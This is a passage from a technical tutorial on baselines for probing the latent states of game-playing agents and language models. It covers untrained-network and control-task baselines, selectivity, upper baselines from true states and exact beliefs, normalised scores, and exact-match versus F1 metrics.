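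The untrained network did worst on small objects, where it barely beat the majority guess and ST-DIM's lead over it was largest, at 0.32. The lead also varied between games. In Pong, the untrained network scored 0.17 and ST-DIM scored 0.81, but in River Raid the scores were 0.34 and 0.36. Without the untrained baseline, the River Raid score would have given a false impression of what ST-DIM had learned.

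The VAE has a lower mean than the untrained network, so training can remove information that random weights would have preserved. However, the VAE did better in 11 games, worse in 9 and the same in 2, and two games account for nearly all of the gap in the mean. In Freeway the untrained network scored 0.50 and the VAE 0.01, and in Montezuma's Revenge the untrained network scored 0.68 and the VAE 0.38. Anand and colleagues point out that a model that reconstructs images loses little by ignoring an object of a few pixels.

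These encoders date from 2019. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) used the same kind of labels to probe two newer world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, in Breakout and Pong. For the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, linear probes had an R² of 0.85 on IRIS and 0.81 on DIAMOND. The baselines were −1.21 for a random model, −1.31 for raw pixels and −0.51 for shuffled labels.

A probe that always predicts the mean gets an R² of 0, so these baselines' scores far below 0 show that the probe fitted noise in its training data. With shuffled labels, ordinary least squares would be expected to score −0.5 if it had about a third as many inputs as training examples. Zhang used the same penalty throughout, and a stronger one would probably have brought the baselines to 0 or above. The results for the paddle's position also suggest that the penalty was too weak. The probe decoded it almost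 perfectly from raw pixels (0.9989) but scored −1.14 on the random model, which is hard to reconcile with Anand and colleagues' results. Because the paddle's position can be decoded from raw pixels, the near-perfect paddle scores of IRIS and DIAMOND are not evidence of learning. The rule of choosing a separate penalty for each latent state applies to baselines too.

### Choosing and repeating the untrained network

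"Untrained" can mean several things when an agent has gone through more than one kind of training. For a language model fine-tuned to play a game, randomizing the weights removes both its knowledge of language and what it learned from the game. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning shows what the model learned from the game. Reporting both baselines separates the effect of pretraining from that of fine-tuning.

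A single random copy may be unusually good or bad. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the comparison as a hypothesis test, with many copies whose weights are drawn afresh. If B copies are probed in exactly the same way as the agent, and k of them score at least as high as the agent, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If all 19 copies score lower than the agent, p is 1/20, or 0.05, and with 99 copies it is 0.01. The 1 in the numerator counts the agent's own result and keeps p from reaching zero. A small p-value means only that random weights rarely do as well as the agent. If the copies all score between 84.5% and 85.5% and the agent scores 86%, p is small, but training has added only about one point.

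### Control tasks and selectivity

Comparing the agent with an untrained network tests whether a probe's accuracy depends on the agent's training. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to test how much the probe itself can memorise. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word in a sentence as one of 45 types, such as singular noun or adjective. The probe's input was the word's vector from ELMo, a 2018 language model.

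The control task assigned each word in the vocabulary one random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags, and used it for every occurrence of the word. If "run" was assigned "adjective", it kept that tag whether the sentence used it as a noun or a verb. A new probe of the same kind was trained on the same vectors with these tags, then scored on sentences it hadn't trained on. Because the tags are random, the probe has to identify each word from its vector and memorise its tag. It can only guess the tags of words that never occurred in training, which limits its score.

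Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table lists it for probes with default settings and for a smaller MLP probe that Hewitt and Liang chose using the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

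The larger MLP gains 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. It can memorise a tag for nearly every word, so its 97.3 on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo's vectors represent parts of speech. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers accuracy on the real task and makes memorising much harder. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably help the MLPs.

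Each word has to keep the same random tag wherever it appears. If a researcher shuffles the labels over individual rows instead, no rule carries over to the test set, and even a probe with a large capacity to memorise will score at chance. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes for a three-way label reached 69% to 91% on 13 language models, and 33.2% on average after such a shuffle. The shuffle confirms the chance level but doesn't measure how much a probe can memorise.

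Shuffling labels across rows can detect whether choosing the best layer and settings on the test set has inflated a probe's score, provided the researcher repeats the whole search on the shuffled labels. With 1,000 independent test rows and a three-way label, the standard error at chance is 1.5 points, so the best of 40 independent attempts would score about 3 points above chance by luck. If the shuffled search gives such a lead, part of the real score comes from this selection.

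Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo with a network that used ELMo's trained word vectors but had random weights in its recurrent layers. They used the linear probe for all three rows below.

| Vectors | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 2 is only 0.3 points more accurate than untrained layers on the real task, which on its own suggests that training taught it almost nothing about parts of speech. The control scores also show that words are harder to identify from layer 2. Hewitt and Liang argue that the probe on layer 2 must therefore rely less on the word's identity and more on what the layer has learned from context. The argument is plausible but indirect, because the control score measures what a probe could have memorised, not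 what the real probe relied on.

### A control task for pairs of entities

Belief-graph probes classify pairs, and it takes some care to choose random labels for pairs so that a probe could memorise the labels. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, probed six language models for whether two countries share a border. As a control, they randomly permuted the labels across the pairs ten times. The probes scored 81% to 87% on real borders and about 50% on the control, for a selectivity of 0.30 to 0.37.

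The control probe was trained on random labels for individual pairs of countries and tested on new pairs, so nothing it memorised could help and it could only score about 50%. Selectivity is then just the real probe's accuracy above chance. A probe could still score well on real borders by using facts about single countries, such as that islands have few neighbours, and this control wouldn't detect that.

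Hewitt and Liang's own control for pairs still follows a rule that the probe can learn. The real task was to find which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. The control randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: always choose itself, the first word or the last word. A bilinear probe scored 89.0 on the real task and 82.4 on the control, so its selectivity was only 6.6. An MLP scored 92.3 and 93.0, a selectivity of −0.7, so probes of pairs can evidently memorise a great deal.

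For an agent in a cooking game, the control also needs to involve the latent state. New test games have new maps, but the names of the objects and rooms return. The unit that gets a random label can therefore be a combination of a pair and the room where the player stands. A researcher would proceed as follows:

1. For every combination, toss a coin once. For instance, (knife, kitchen) might draw "yes" when the player is in the kitchen or the hallway and "no" when the player is in any other room.
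2. Give all rows with that combination the drawn label, in the training games and the test games, wherever the knife really is.
3. Train a new probe with the same formula, inputs and tuning procedure as the real one.
4. Score it on the test games, and repeat everything with about ten new sets of coin tosses.

If "yes" isn't equally common for all pairs in the real data, the coin should be weighted to match each pair's real frequency.

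Suppose there are six rooms, the player is equally often in each, and the coin is fair. A probe that ignores the latent state can still memorise the more common answer for each pair. In six tosses, the more common side comes up 3.94 times on average, so this probe scores 66%. A control score close to 66% means the probe memorised the pairs and little else. If the control score is 90%, the probe also decoded the player's room and memorised a separate answer for each room. It could then do the same with real labels, for example by learning that the knife tends to be in the kitchen when the player is in the pantry.

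This control is a fair test only for a probe that could learn such a table. An additive probe can't, for the same reason that it can't track the player from room to room. Its formula would keep its control score low, so any high selectivity would need an explanation other than a good representation.

### Does selectivity measure the probe or the representation?

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) argue in *Probing via Prompting* that Hewitt and Liang are not quite right to say that only the probe itself can learn a control task. To memorise a random tag for "run", a probe has to recognise "run" in the vectors, and some representations make that easier than others.

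The experiments applied a linear probe, an MLP and a new prompting method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In the prompting method, the model gives the tag as its next token, and training adjusts only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens before the sentence.

| Model | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-2 | Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
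| Trained GPT-2 | MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Trained GPT-2 | Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Random weights | Prompting | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| Random weights | MLP | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Random weights | Linear | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

Control accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. It fell for all three methods when the weights were random instead of trained, and for prompting it fell from 74.48 to 7.66. The two baselines also rank the methods in opposite ways. Prompting is the worst of the three by selectivity on the trained model but the best by its score on the untrained model, where it gets only 13.14, close to the 12.58 from always guessing the most common tag.

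The comparison with an untrained model isn't neutral either. A prompt works through all the model's layers, and random layers may prevent it from learning anything. Li, Cotterell and Sachan suggest a similar explanation. So the low score on an untrained model may not mean that, with a trained model, the prompt itself learns less of the task.

Hewitt and Liang can reply that selectivity always measured a probe and a representation together. They compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their materials as well as their skill, and they report different selectivities for two layers of ELMo with the same probe. On this reading, the objection rules out only some uses of selectivity. Comparing several probes on the same latent states is fair, because they all have the same information to memorise from. Comparing one probe across two agents mixes how well each agent represents the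 fact with how easily the probe can identify words or rooms in that agent's latent state.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports that in two language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, selectivity was negative throughout training for the length of a grammatical dependency and for a word's depth in the sentence structure. The paper's explanation is that a linear probe can easily identify the word, which determines its random label, while length and depth depend on context. Selectivity still rose during training. A negative value therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

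The same study has the opposite distortion in tasks about word sequences. The control probes couldn't predict labels for words absent from their training data, and selectivity was higher than the real score, so the control score must have been below zero. Reports should therefore give both scores as well as their difference. Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the standard check on probe accuracy, but they treat low selectivity as inconclusive, which is the safer reading.

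### Random labels along a chain or an episode

Labels from an agent's episodes often depend on the time step. Early in a game, few objects have moved, and late in the game, the player holds many of them. Shuffling labels across all steps would destroy this pattern and make the control too easy to beat.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels, which preserves the order of labels within each sequence. For a game-playing agent, game 12 would get all the labels of game 47, in order. The study tested networks that track a hidden state through a sequence of symbols, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Probes trained on the real labels scored between 94% and 100%. The control probes, trained on shuffled labels, scored about 50%, 24% and 18% on the three tasks. Guessing from the position in the sequence alone would give the same scores, so nothing else helped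 these probes predict the shuffled labels.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) uses two controls that separate different effects of position. Mehrafarin and Konstas took the activations at each token while a language model reasoned step by step, and copied them one at a time into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled a copied state "recovering" if that run gave the right answer and "failed" otherwise. A linear probe predicted the label from the state. States early in the chain recover the answer more often, so the probe might only have been detecting a state's position in the chain.

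In their origin control, all states at a given position get the same random label, whichever question they belong to. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying the position. In the within-position control, they shuffle the real labels among the states at each position, so every position keeps its real success rate but the labels no longer match the questions. The table gives the AUROC averaged over 25 reasoning tasks. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random recovering state above a random failed one, so guessing gives 0.5.

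| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The within-position control most directly tests whether the real probe relied on position, because it preserves the pattern that the probe might have exploited. Position alone raised the score above guessing by only about 0.05 for LLaMA and 0.03 for Qwen, so it doesn't explain most of the real score. The origin control scores higher because telling positions apart helps a probe predict its arbitrary labels more than it helps predict the real success rates.

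Selectivity against the within-position control was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, but the weakest case shows that positive selectivity doesn't establish that a probe beats guessing. On questions about causes, Qwen's probe scored 0.524 with a selectivity of 0.042, so its control must have scored 0.482, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The real score varied by 0.053 between subsets of the questions, so it can't be distinguished from 0.5. The control's shortfall below 0.5 accounts for 0.018 of the selectivity.

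A shuffled control can also provide a scale for numerical errors. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) probed three world models (DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel) for positions and velocities in simple physics tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. They trained a control probe to predict shuffled targets from the true state of the environment, measured its error on the real targets, and reported every other error as a percentage of that error.

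The shuffled targets are unrelated to the input, so the control probe can do little better than predict the average. This makes it the numerical counterpart of the majority baseline. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control, it doesn't test memorisation. It also doesn't show how well an untrained encoder would do. But all models share one control, so the percentages are comparable and don't depend on what each model's latent state makes easy to memorise.

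In most conditions, the probes' errors were at most 7% of the control's for positions, and between 3% and 22% for velocities. If the probes' errors are distributed similarly to the control's, a ratio of 22% corresponds to an R² of about 0.95 (1 − 0.22²). Liétard and colleagues' "probe error reduction" is one minus this ratio, so 22% would be a reduction of 0.78.

### Matching the baseline to the doubt

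| Doubt about a high score | Baseline to compare with | What could still explain a clear lead |
|---|---|---|
| One label is much commoner than the rest | Commonest label, for each pair if there are pairs | Anything in the probe's inputs |
| The error has no obvious scale | Prediction of the average, or a shuffled-target control | Anything in the probe's inputs |
| The entity codes give the answer away | Random numbers in place of the latent state | Information copied from the observation |
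| Any network would pass the fact on | Same architecture with random weights, drawn several times | Earlier training, or a shortcut the agent learned |
| Pre-training supplied the fact, not the game | Same model before it trained on the game | A shortcut learned in the game |
| The probe memorised words, rooms or pairs | Control task with one random label for each | Information that an untrained network also passes on |
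| The label follows the step number | Labels shuffled between games at the same step | Other cues within the step |
| The best of many attempts was lucky | The whole search repeated on shuffled labels | Any real cue, including a shortcut |

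## Upper baselines: the true state and supervised encoders

If a probe locates the knife correctly 84% of the time, the remaining 16 points may be out of reach for any agent, because the cook may have moved the knife unseen or the probe's format may prevent it from giving the right answer. An upper baseline is the score the same probe reaches when it receives the true state or the best available substitute. The three common inputs are the simulator's record, the output of an encoder trained on the labels, and the exact belief.

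### Copying the true state

In the GATA test, Adhikari and colleagues replaced the belief graph with the seen graph. For each pair of entities, the probe then received the same ten zeros and ones that it had to predict.

A linear probe can solve this task perfectly, and its weights can be written down without any training. For relation r, give the r-th number in the pair's slice a weight of 10, give the other nine numbers and both entity embeddings a weight of 0, and set the bias to −5:

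sᵣ = 10·Gᵢⱼ,ᵣ − 5

The score is 5 (probability 0.993) when the relation holds and −5 (probability 0.007) when it doesn't. The weights on the slice form ten times the identity matrix, so the probe copies its input. It gets all ten answers right for every pair in every game, an exact match of 1.00. The loss is about 0.067 per pair, and larger weights can bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

The trained probe scored 0.97. The missing 0.03 must come from the training procedure or the data. A limit of linear probes can't explain it, and neither can differences between the training and test games, because the probe also scored 0.97 on its training games.

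If the data are in order, every negative pair has the same slice of ten zeros, so only the embeddings distinguish one negative pair from another. Yet the probe predicted a relation for 4% of them. The embeddings could have caused this if training stopped while the weights on the slice were still small, because the probe would then still rely partly on which entities are usually related.

An error in the data could produce a similar score. Suppose the code matched each graph with the labels from the next step. A probe that copies its input would then be wrong whenever a pair's relations changed between the two steps, and if 3% of pairs changed, it would score 0.97. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher can apply the handwritten weights to the stored data. A score of 1.00 would mean that the graphs and labels agree and that training caused the lower score, while a score of 0.97 would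 mean that they disagree. Adhikari and colleagues don't report such a check.

A high score on the true state therefore shows that the labels, code and optimiser work well enough, and that the probe can solve the task when it receives the information in that format. The 0.97 applies to a graph with a separate slice for each pair, whereas Tr-DRQN has one memory vector for the whole step. A fairer upper baseline for Tr-DRQN would flatten the true graph into a single vector and feed it to the probe in the same way as the memory. An additive probe would fail to follow the player even with this perfect input, and the low baseline would reveal the probe's limitation.

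The same check would have helped with the maps decoded from GPT-OSS-20B. The linear probe would also have failed if it had been given the complete true grid instead of the activations, which would have suggested that the probe, not the model, caused the failure.

### What an agent could learn from the observations

The true state isn't derived from the agent's observations, so a probe's high score on it doesn't show that an agent could have inferred the facts. For example, the true state includes where the cook took the knife even if the player has no way to find out.

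GATA's labels avoid part of this problem because the seen graph leaves out undiscovered facts. *Constructing Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs from Interactive Text-based Games* (2023) uses the same target for a system that builds graphs from TextWorld's descriptions, since an agent has no access to the full graph. But GATA must still extract each seen fact from text and keep it in a memory of 64 numbers. The 19-point gap between the true graph and the belief graph trained by observation generation (OG) could come from difficulty reading the text, limited memory or a training task that didn't reward keeping the facts.

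A supervised encoder helps separate these causes. It has the same architecture as the agent's encoder and receives the same observations, but it trains on the probe's labels. If it also scores poorly, the architecture, the observations or the amount of data is probably limiting the score. If it scores well, the agent could have represented the facts, but its own training didn't lead it to do so in a form the probe can read.

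On the Atari games, training the encoder with labels raised the best mean F1 from 0.68 to 0.82. With that architecture and dataset, even the supervised encoder fell 0.18 short of a perfect score. The supervised score isn't a strict upper bound, because a supervised encoder can overfit a small set of labels, and an encoder trained on many more unlabelled observations might beat it.

Adhikari and colleagues had most of what they needed for such a baseline. *Building Dynamic Knowledge Graphs from Text-based Games* (2019) had introduced a supervised graph updater for TextWorld and a dataset of more than 300,000 examples. Adhikari's team adapted the method for GATA-GTP, the variant trained on true graphs of what the agent has seen, which updates its graph with written commands such as "add player shed at". They could have run the same probe on the resulting graph, but they report no probe score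 for it.

If GATA-GTP had scored 0.85, for example, training on labels would have recovered 7 of OG's 19 missing points. The comparison would still mix the effect of the labels with that of the updater's design, because GATA-GTP's updater writes commands while GATA's decodes a graph from a hidden vector. Training GATA's updater on the probe's labels would be a cleaner test.

### The exact belief as a ceiling

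If an environment is small enough and its rules are known, a researcher can compute the exact belief state from the agent's history. No method that uses only that history can predict the world state better on average. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the belief's log-likelihood as an upper bound.

The ceiling follows from the cross-entropy loss. Suppose the history supports the belief b, and a probe assigns the probabilities q. Its expected loss is

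−Σₛ b(s) ln q(s) = −Σₛ b(s) ln b(s) + Σₛ b(s) ln [b(s)/q(s)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the belief, which doesn't depend on the probe. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals b. The lowest possible loss is therefore the entropy. The highest possible accuracy is the average of the belief's largest probability.

In the example of the cook and the knife, suppose the exact belief gives the kitchen a probability of 0.81. A probe that answers "kitchen" reaches the accuracy ceiling whether it assigns that answer 0.81 or 0.95, but its expected loss is 0.49 in the first case and 0.61 in the second. The loss therefore shows when a probe is overconfident.

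In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) computed such a ceiling for ordinary-looking text. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions at each token. The active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. He then trained a small transformer on about 102 million tokens of this text, without giving it the active direction.

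An ideal observer who knew the rules of the ring and the writer's exact token probabilities named the active direction correctly 76.2% of the time. A linear probe on the small transformer was right 57.7% of the time. The probe was 42 points below the upper baseline set by the true direction, but no reader of the text could have recovered 24 of those points. Even 76.2% is a demanding standard, because the transformer had to learn the rules and probabilities from examples, while the observer already knew them.

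### Comparing latent states with exact beliefs

The exact belief can also be the probe's target. The upper baseline is then an R² of 1, which a latent state reaches if the belief is a linear function of it.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) reports this test on small transformers trained to predict symbols from random processes with hidden states. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states, and its exact beliefs form a fractal pattern when plotted. A linear map from the transformer's 64 final activations reproduced the pattern, including on the 80% of inputs held out from fitting. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs between inputs and fitted the map again, it sent every input to the centre of the plot.

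A second process, RRXOR, repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer can hold 36 distinct beliefs about the process's state, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next bit. The belief could be decoded linearly from the activations of all layers together, but not from the final layer alone. Distances between the decoded beliefs matched distances between the exact beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions. A researcher who probed only the final layer would have found a large gap to the upper baseline and could have wrongly concluded that the network had lost the belief.

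The results of Hennig and colleagues suggest that this linear form is not universal, at least in networks trained to predict reward, although *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) calls it universal across several kinds of network, including recurrent ones. Hennig and colleagues trained recurrent networks on two versions of a task from experiments with mice, in which an odour signals that a reward may follow after a delay. The task had 25 hidden states. A linear map from the networks' 50 units explained 61% of the variation in the exact beliefs in one version and 67% in the other, compared with 38% and 41% before training.

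Networks with only two units also estimated future reward accurately, although a linear map recovered less of the belief from them. Predicting expected reward, a single number, may require only part of the belief, so a gap between the recovered belief and the exact one doesn't mean that an agent lacks information it needs.

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, found direct evidence that agents keep the information relevant to reward. They trained recurrent agents to estimate the future reward of each action and measured the mutual information between the agents' hidden states and the exact beliefs (how many bits one reveals about the other). When they added random variables with no effect on the reward, the hidden states' information about those variables fell during training, while their information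 about the relevant ones rose. An agent would score worse for discarding irrelevant information if the upper baseline covered every fact in the simulator.

One task was a T-shaped maze with a corridor 50 steps long. The agent learns from its first observation whether the treasure will be up or down at the far end, and must remember this. Its history always determines which of the 102 states it is in, so the maximum is log₂ 102, or 6.67 bits. The best agents reached an estimated 6.5 bits, 97% of the maximum. The estimate came from a neural network trained for the purpose, so it doesn't show that a linear probe could recover the belief.

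The 97% can also mislead, because some bits are more useful than others. The 102 states combine 51 positions with two treasure locations. An agent that knew its position but had forgotten the first observation would have log₂ 51, or 5.67 bits, which is 85% of the maximum, but it would still turn the wrong way half the time.

A state from which the belief can be decoded may also contain much more than the belief. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains MLPs to map in both directions, from the agent's state to the exact belief and back. In a task with two slot machines, even untrained recurrent layers gave a low error in the first direction, because they kept a more detailed record of the history than the belief requires, and the MLP could compute the belief from it. The reverse direction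 revealed this extra detail, because the belief alone can't predict the parts of the history that it leaves out.

After training, the error in the reverse direction remained high for the recurrent layers. It was lowest for a compact layer in agents that also learned to predict their next observation and reward. The same layer had a higher error in agents trained on reward alone, although both kinds of agent played the slot machines almost optimally. Like the two-unit networks, these agents show that good play doesn't require a state equivalent to the exact belief.

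### The normalised score

Researchers can place a probe's score on a scale between its two baselines:

normalised score = (probe − lower) / (upper − lower)

A value of 0 means the probe does no better than the lower baseline, and 1 means it matches the upper one. For OG's exact match on the test games, the value is (0.78 − 0.49) / (0.97 − 0.49) = 0.60.

The value depends heavily on the baselines and on which pairs are included. The table shows recalculated values for OG, for the graph trained by contrastive observation classification (COC) and for Tr-DRQN. The row with five negatives per positive is calculated assuming that the accuracy on each kind of pair stays fixed.

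| Pairs counted and baselines used | Lower | Upper | OG | COC | Tr-DRQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds equally; random graph and true graph | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| The same, with the handwritten copying weights as upper baseline | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Positive pairs only | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Both kinds equally, with Tr-DRQN as lower baseline | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
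| Five negatives for each positive | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.06 | −0.12 | −0.23 |
| Negative pairs only | 0.99 | 0.96 | 4.33 | 5.00 | 5.33 |

With Tr-DRQN as the lower baseline, the normalised score measures how much more the probe recovers from a belief graph than from an ordinary recurrent memory, and OG's score drops to 0.24. An untrained copy of GATA's updater would be a better lower baseline for measuring what training added, but nobody has reported one. If an untrained copy scored 0.65, OG's normalised score would be 0.41.

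The last row is meaningless because the random graph scores higher than the true graph on negative pairs. This makes the denominator negative, so the worst probe gets the highest score. The formula only makes sense if the upper baseline is clearly above the lower one.

The two baselines can also coincide. Balcells and colleagues compared belief probes on language models with what a linear map could recover from the correct next-symbol probabilities. For Mess3, those probabilities and the exact beliefs are linear transformations of each other, so this lower baseline reaches an R² of 1. The denominator is then zero, and no linear probe can show that a model represents the belief in addition to the prediction.

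Even a positive denominator magnifies errors if it is small. If the probe's score is uncertain by 4 points, the normalised score is uncertain by about 8 points with a denominator of 0.48 and by 16 points with a denominator of 0.25. Errors in the baselines add to this uncertainty.

R² is itself normalised between a lower baseline, the squared error from always predicting the average, and an upper baseline of zero error. In Jerpelea's test, the probe had an R² of 0.49 for the exact belief. Its accuracy in identifying the active direction, normalised between chance (one in eight) and the ideal observer's accuracy, was (0.577 − 0.125) / (0.762 − 0.125) = 0.71. So one could describe the same model as 49% or 71% of the way to the ideal, depending on the measure.

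Jerpelea also trained a control model on text with the same eight directions but with jumps to any of the other seven. This model learned to recognise the directions but not their order on the ring, and its probe was right 52% of the time on the original text. With 52% as the lower baseline, the normalised score is only 0.24. This score measures the benefit of training on the ring, whereas the 0.71 also includes everything that helps to recognise a direction from the words.

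For the same reason, GATA's 0.60 doesn't mean the agent has learned 60% of its world's state. Suppose one agent's probe gets half the positive pairs and all the negative pairs right, while another's gets 75% of each right. Both average 0.75, which is a normalised score of 0.50 with baselines of 0.50 and 1.00. But the first probe misses half of the true relations and reports no false ones, while the second misses a quarter and reports a relation for a quarter of the unrelated pairs.

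## Reading exact match and macro-F1

Two probes with the same average accuracy of 0.75 can make very different mistakes. One may miss half of the true relations and report no false ones, while the other may classify three-quarters of the related pairs and three-quarters of the unrelated pairs correctly. Their precision, recall and F1 scores will differ.

### Scores from counts

For one relation, a true positive (TP) is a pair for which the probe correctly reports the relation. A false positive (FP) is a pair for which it reports the relation wrongly, and a false negative (FN) is a pair for which it misses it. Then

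precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of reported relations that hold, and recall is the share of existing relations that the probe reports. F1 is their harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower of the two. A probe with a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.50 has an F1 of 0.67, while a probe with 0.75 on both has an F1 of 0.75. The formula for F1 doesn't include correct "no" answers, so adding a thousand unrelated pairs that the probe correctly rejects leaves F1 the same.

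Exact match is the share of examples on which every answer is right, including the "no" answers. In the GATA test, an example was one pair with ten answers, so a probe that correctly reported "at" but added a false "in" got no credit for that pair. If each of the ten answers were right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, exact match would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

### How much has to be right at once

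Exact match is harder to achieve on larger examples because everything in the example must be right. GATA's probe had an exact match of 0.97 on pairs when given the true graph. If a state contained 40 such pairs and the errors were independent, the probe would get only 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%, of whole states right.

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) reported exact match for two sizes of example. The researchers fine-tuned two pre-trained language models, BART and T5, to predict how text from two domains continues, then froze them. Each Alchemy text began with the contents of seven beakers, followed by instructions people had written for draining, pouring and mixing the coloured liquids in them. The TextWorld texts recorded commands and replies from games with a fixed room layout and varying objects.

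For each fact, the probe received the average of the model's activations at the words for the entity, or for both entities if the fact was a relation. It also received the model's encoding of a sentence stating the fact. In Alchemy, the probe applied a linear map to the activations and predicted the contents whose encoding had the largest dot product with the result. In TextWorld, a bilinear probe labelled each fact as true, false or unknown.

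Entity exact match requires every fact about one entity or pair to be right, and state exact match requires every fact about the whole situation to be right. The table gives both as percentages. The "no change" baseline predicts that everything stays in its initial state, and the last baseline always predicts an entity's most frequent final state.

| Source of the prediction | Alchemy: entity | Alchemy: state | TextWorld: entity | TextWorld: state |
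|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| Probe on BART, not fine-tuned | 69.3 | 1.1 | 91.1 | 23.2 |
| Probe on a model fine-tuned without pre-training | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Probe on random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| No change | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Most frequent final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

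In Alchemy, the probe on T5 got three-quarters of the beakers right but only a seventh of the states. Independent errors on seven beakers would give almost the same figure (0.755⁷ = 0.14). For BART, independent errors would give 0.13, but the actual score was 0.076. One reason is that some beakers were harder than others, which lowers the chance of getting every beaker right at the same average accuracy. BART's probe was wrong on 44.6% of the beakers that the instructions had changed and on 13.3% of the others. If the chances for two beakers are 0.5 and 1, they average 0.75, but the chance of getting both right is 0.50. It would be 0.56 (0.75²) if each beaker's chance were 0.75.

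Scoring by entity or by state can also change which method looks better. In TextWorld, predicting the most frequent final state was the best of the last three baselines by entity and the worst by state. It was right about most entities, but almost every state contained at least one that it got wrong. With random weights as the lower baseline and 100% as the upper one, BART's normalised score in TextWorld is 0.81 by entity and 0.42 by state.

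Li, Nye and Andreas conclude that pre-training contributed more than fine-tuning. The TextWorld scores support this at both the entity and state levels. In Alchemy, BART without fine-tuning scored 6.5 points higher than the model without pre-training at the entity level, but 0.4 points lower at the state level. The Alchemy state scores are so close to zero that this reversal means little, so the entity scores are more informative there.

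A low state score may also come from errors on a few hard kinds of fact. In TextWorld, BART's probe got every property, such as "open", right in 94.5% of states, but every relation right in only 49.6%. It got both right in 48.7%, so about 0.9% of states failed on properties alone. The error rate was 11.8% for directions such as "east of" and 0.35% for "closed".

A low state score does not show that the information is missing. A BART decoder trained to write out the final Alchemy state from the same encodings got 53.5% of the states exactly right, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe. A decoder is a very expressive probe, but it got no states right from a randomly initialised model's encodings, so it could not have worked out the states entirely by itself.

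### Macro-F1 and micro-F1

Suppose a probe of a cooking agent produces these counts for three relations.

| Relation | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at | 54 | 6 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| in | 24 | 6 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| north_of | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| All three pooled | 79 | 13 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Macro-F1 is the mean of the three F1 scores, (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.17) / 3 = 0.62. Micro-F1 uses the pooled counts, 158 / (158 + 13 + 21) = 0.82.

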